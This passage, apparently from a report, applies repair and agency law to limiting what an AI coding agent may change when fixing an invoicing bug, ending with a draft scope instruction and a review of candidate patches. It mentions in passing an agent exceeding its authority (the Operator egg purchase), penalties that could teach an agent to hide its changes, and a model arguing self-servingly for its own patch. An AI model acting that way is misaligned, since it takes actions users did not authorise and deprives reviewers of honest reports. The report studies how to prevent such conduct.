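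Boeglin suggests that developers could also imitate legal remedies when they set an agent's rewards. Some remedies only take away the gain from a wrongful act, while punitive damages leave the wrongdoer worse off. The difference matters if reviewers miss some of the overreach. Suppose a working repair earns 1 point and reviewers catch a patch like B a quarter of the time. If they only cancel the point when they catch it, the patch still averages 0.75 points. They would have to give it −3 points each time to bring the average to zero. But harsh penalties might teach an agent to hide its changes or to avoid repairs altogether.

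Courts judge a change after it has been made, but an agent has to decide before making it. The supplier in *Schütz* waited years for an answer, which an agent with invoices due tonight can't do.

Agency law answers this objection better than patent law does. Kolt explains that, under the Restatement, even an agent with detailed instructions must decide what to do at the time of acting. A court then asks what the agent could reasonably have believed at that time. According to Desai and Riedl, a principal who gives an agent broad discretion may later regret it but is still bound by the agent's reasonable acts. So although the court judges the act afterward, it uses a standard the agent could have applied before acting.

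Boeglin also discusses a distinction between conduct rules, which guide the public, and decision rules, which tell officials how to judge. A firm could use both, for example by telling the agent not to change how refunds work and telling the reviewer to reject any patch that alters the saved invoice for a refund. The agent's rule covers refunds that have no saved invoice, and the reviewer's rule is easy to apply.

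Software also has the advantage that a firm can judge a finished patch before using it, whereas a court could examine a refilled camera only after somebody had refilled it. Reviewing the result beforehand works less well for actions that take effect immediately, such as sending invoices. For these, Desai and Riedl propose that an agent explain its plan before doing anything it can't reverse, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding. They caution that an explanation may not reflect how the system reached its decision, and that it can give users false confidence.

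Requiring an agent to ask first is also not enough. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to get permission before significant actions, but a Washington Post columnist reported that it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without checking first. Riedl and Desai use the eggs to show how circumstances can change what an agent has implied authority to do. When an outbreak of bird flu makes every price high, an agent told to "buy at the best price" has to decide whether the user still wants eggs.

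Lawyers can use a list of factors to argue either side, as patch C shows under *Schütz*. This is more worrying when an AI agent applies the list to its own work, because a language model can write a fluent case for almost any patch and choose which factors to emphasize after seeing the result.

Boeglin replies that the law is more predictable than this suggests. Its inconsistencies affect its broad purposes more than its application to particular facts, and US appeals courts affirm more than 90 percent of the district court decisions that reach them. But higher courts reversed the decisions below in three famous repair cases (*Aro*, the cotton-tie case and the camera case) and changed the result twice in a fourth, *Schütz*. These disputes were unusually hard, so they are weak evidence about ordinary repairs. Patch C is also a hard dispute, however, and a firm needs guidance mainly for patches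 like it.

Broad principles are no more precise. Kolt and colleagues point out that an instruction such as "uphold fairness" comes with only a few short examples, while the law has a large body of decided cases. They also describe work on case-based alignment, in which an AI system consults earlier decisions. A firm could build a small collection of its own. If it had rejected a new library last March and recorded why, the agent would have a better guide to patch C than any list of factors.

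Legal decisions also come with reasons that others can check. A firm could require a written reason for each disputed factor and have someone other than the agent judge it. The reviewer may still be wrong, but the agent can't settle the dispute in its own favor.

**Legal tests depend on the kind of change made, while impact measures depend on its size.** The two can conflict. If a working repair earns 1 point and the penalty has a weight of 1, patch B scores 0.73. An agent that hadn't thought of patch A would choose patch B over no repair, because restoring the last line outweighs losing refunds. Under a rule about authority, no benefit would make up for the missing permission.

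On the other hand, a rule about authority treats every unauthorized change alike, whether it is an unrequested comment in the code or a deleted database. Some legal rules do depend on the amount of change, such as the tax rules on replacing a building's windows.

A firm can use both tests in sequence. It first rejects patches that don't restore the function, then those that need permission the agent doesn't have, and then compares the sizes of the remaining patches. A large benefit therefore can't justify an unauthorized change, and the firm still prefers a one-line repair to a 40-line one. But if no authorized repair exists, the agent has to leave the fault in place until somebody answers its request for permission.

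A last difficulty is that an agent can't search centuries of legal decisions before deleting two characters. Boeglin replies that an AI system can use legal rules as guidance without following every one exactly, and can focus on serious risks. For a single repair, a short instruction can hold most of what agency law offers.

### A draft scope instruction

The draft below is original to this report, and nobody has tested it on an agent. It is for the invoicing program, so another system would need different details.

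> Invoices leave out the last line of the order. Repair this so that every line of an order appears on its invoice and the totals match. Write a test that fails now and passes after the repair. If it already passes, change nothing and tell me. Use this morning's version of the program as the working reference, along with its saved invoices once you have added the missing lines. Keep everything else that people or other programs can do with the program today, documented or not, including refunds, the tax export, the invoice format and the warning about wrong totals. Keep the same libraries and code structure too. Undo each part of your patch in turn. If the new test and all the older tests still pass without a part, leave it out, or list it and explain why the repair needs it. Compare the result with the last version that we approved as a whole. If less than 70 percent of that version's lines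 survive, deliver the repair but make no further ones until someone has reviewed the whole program. Tell me what you changed, what you could not check, which other faults you found and what depended on this fault. Ask before changing anything I have told you to keep, and describe the effect I would notice. If invoices are due before I can answer, pause the mailing and tell me.

Points 3 and 6 deliberately use different versions of the program. This morning's version includes recent features that the repair should keep. Comparing against the last approved version shows how much many small repairs have together changed the program.

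Point 4 describes its list as a set of examples because an agent might otherwise infer that a ban on particular changes allows all others, just as permission for particular acts can suggest that there is no general permission.

The reporting duty in point 7 also has a counterpart in agency law. Kolt explains that a human agent must make a reasonable effort to inform the principal of facts that matter to the work, including facts the agent should know. But Kolt adds that it is unclear how to establish what an AI agent knows or should know. The duty in the draft therefore covers things a reviewer can look for in a report, including a statement of what the agent could not check.

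**Patch A** passes. The test for the last line fails before the repair and succeeds afterwards, and undoing the patch's only change brings the fault back. The agent still has to disclose that the sales report will now count the last line twice.

**Patch B** fails at point 4 when somebody reruns a saved refund. If no saved order contains a refund, the removal check should still find the four extra lines, provided the agent treats them as a separate part.

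**Patch C** needs permission under point 4. The draft settles this dispute only because its last sentence protects the libraries and the code structure. A firm that cares only about the invoices could delete that sentence, and patch C would then pass. But if patch A works, the agent has no reason to ask for the rewrite.

**Patch D** changes the format, which point 4 protects, and keeps none of the approved version's lines. **Patch E** fails at point 2, however small it is.

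The draft doesn't settle every repair, even when patch A is the only candidate. Suppose the sales staff noticed two years ago that the last line of an order never reached the customer, and have since used that line for notes to each other, such as "pays late, ask for a deposit". Patch A would print these notes on the invoices. Point 2 requires this because a note is a line of the order, but point 4 forbids it because the staff would lose the ability to write a line that customers don't see. The agent could leave out lines without a price, but the firm also lists free samples without one, and customers use those lines to check their deliveries.

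Methods of legal interpretation don't settle the conflict by themselves. Kolt and colleagues list textual and purposive interpretation among the options a designer must choose between. A textual reading of "every line" includes the notes, while a purposive reading excludes them because an invoice is meant to tell customers what they received and what they owe. An agent that noticed the problem would ask about it under point 7, but the clerk may not know about the notes, and the draft doesn't say who can answer for the sales staff.
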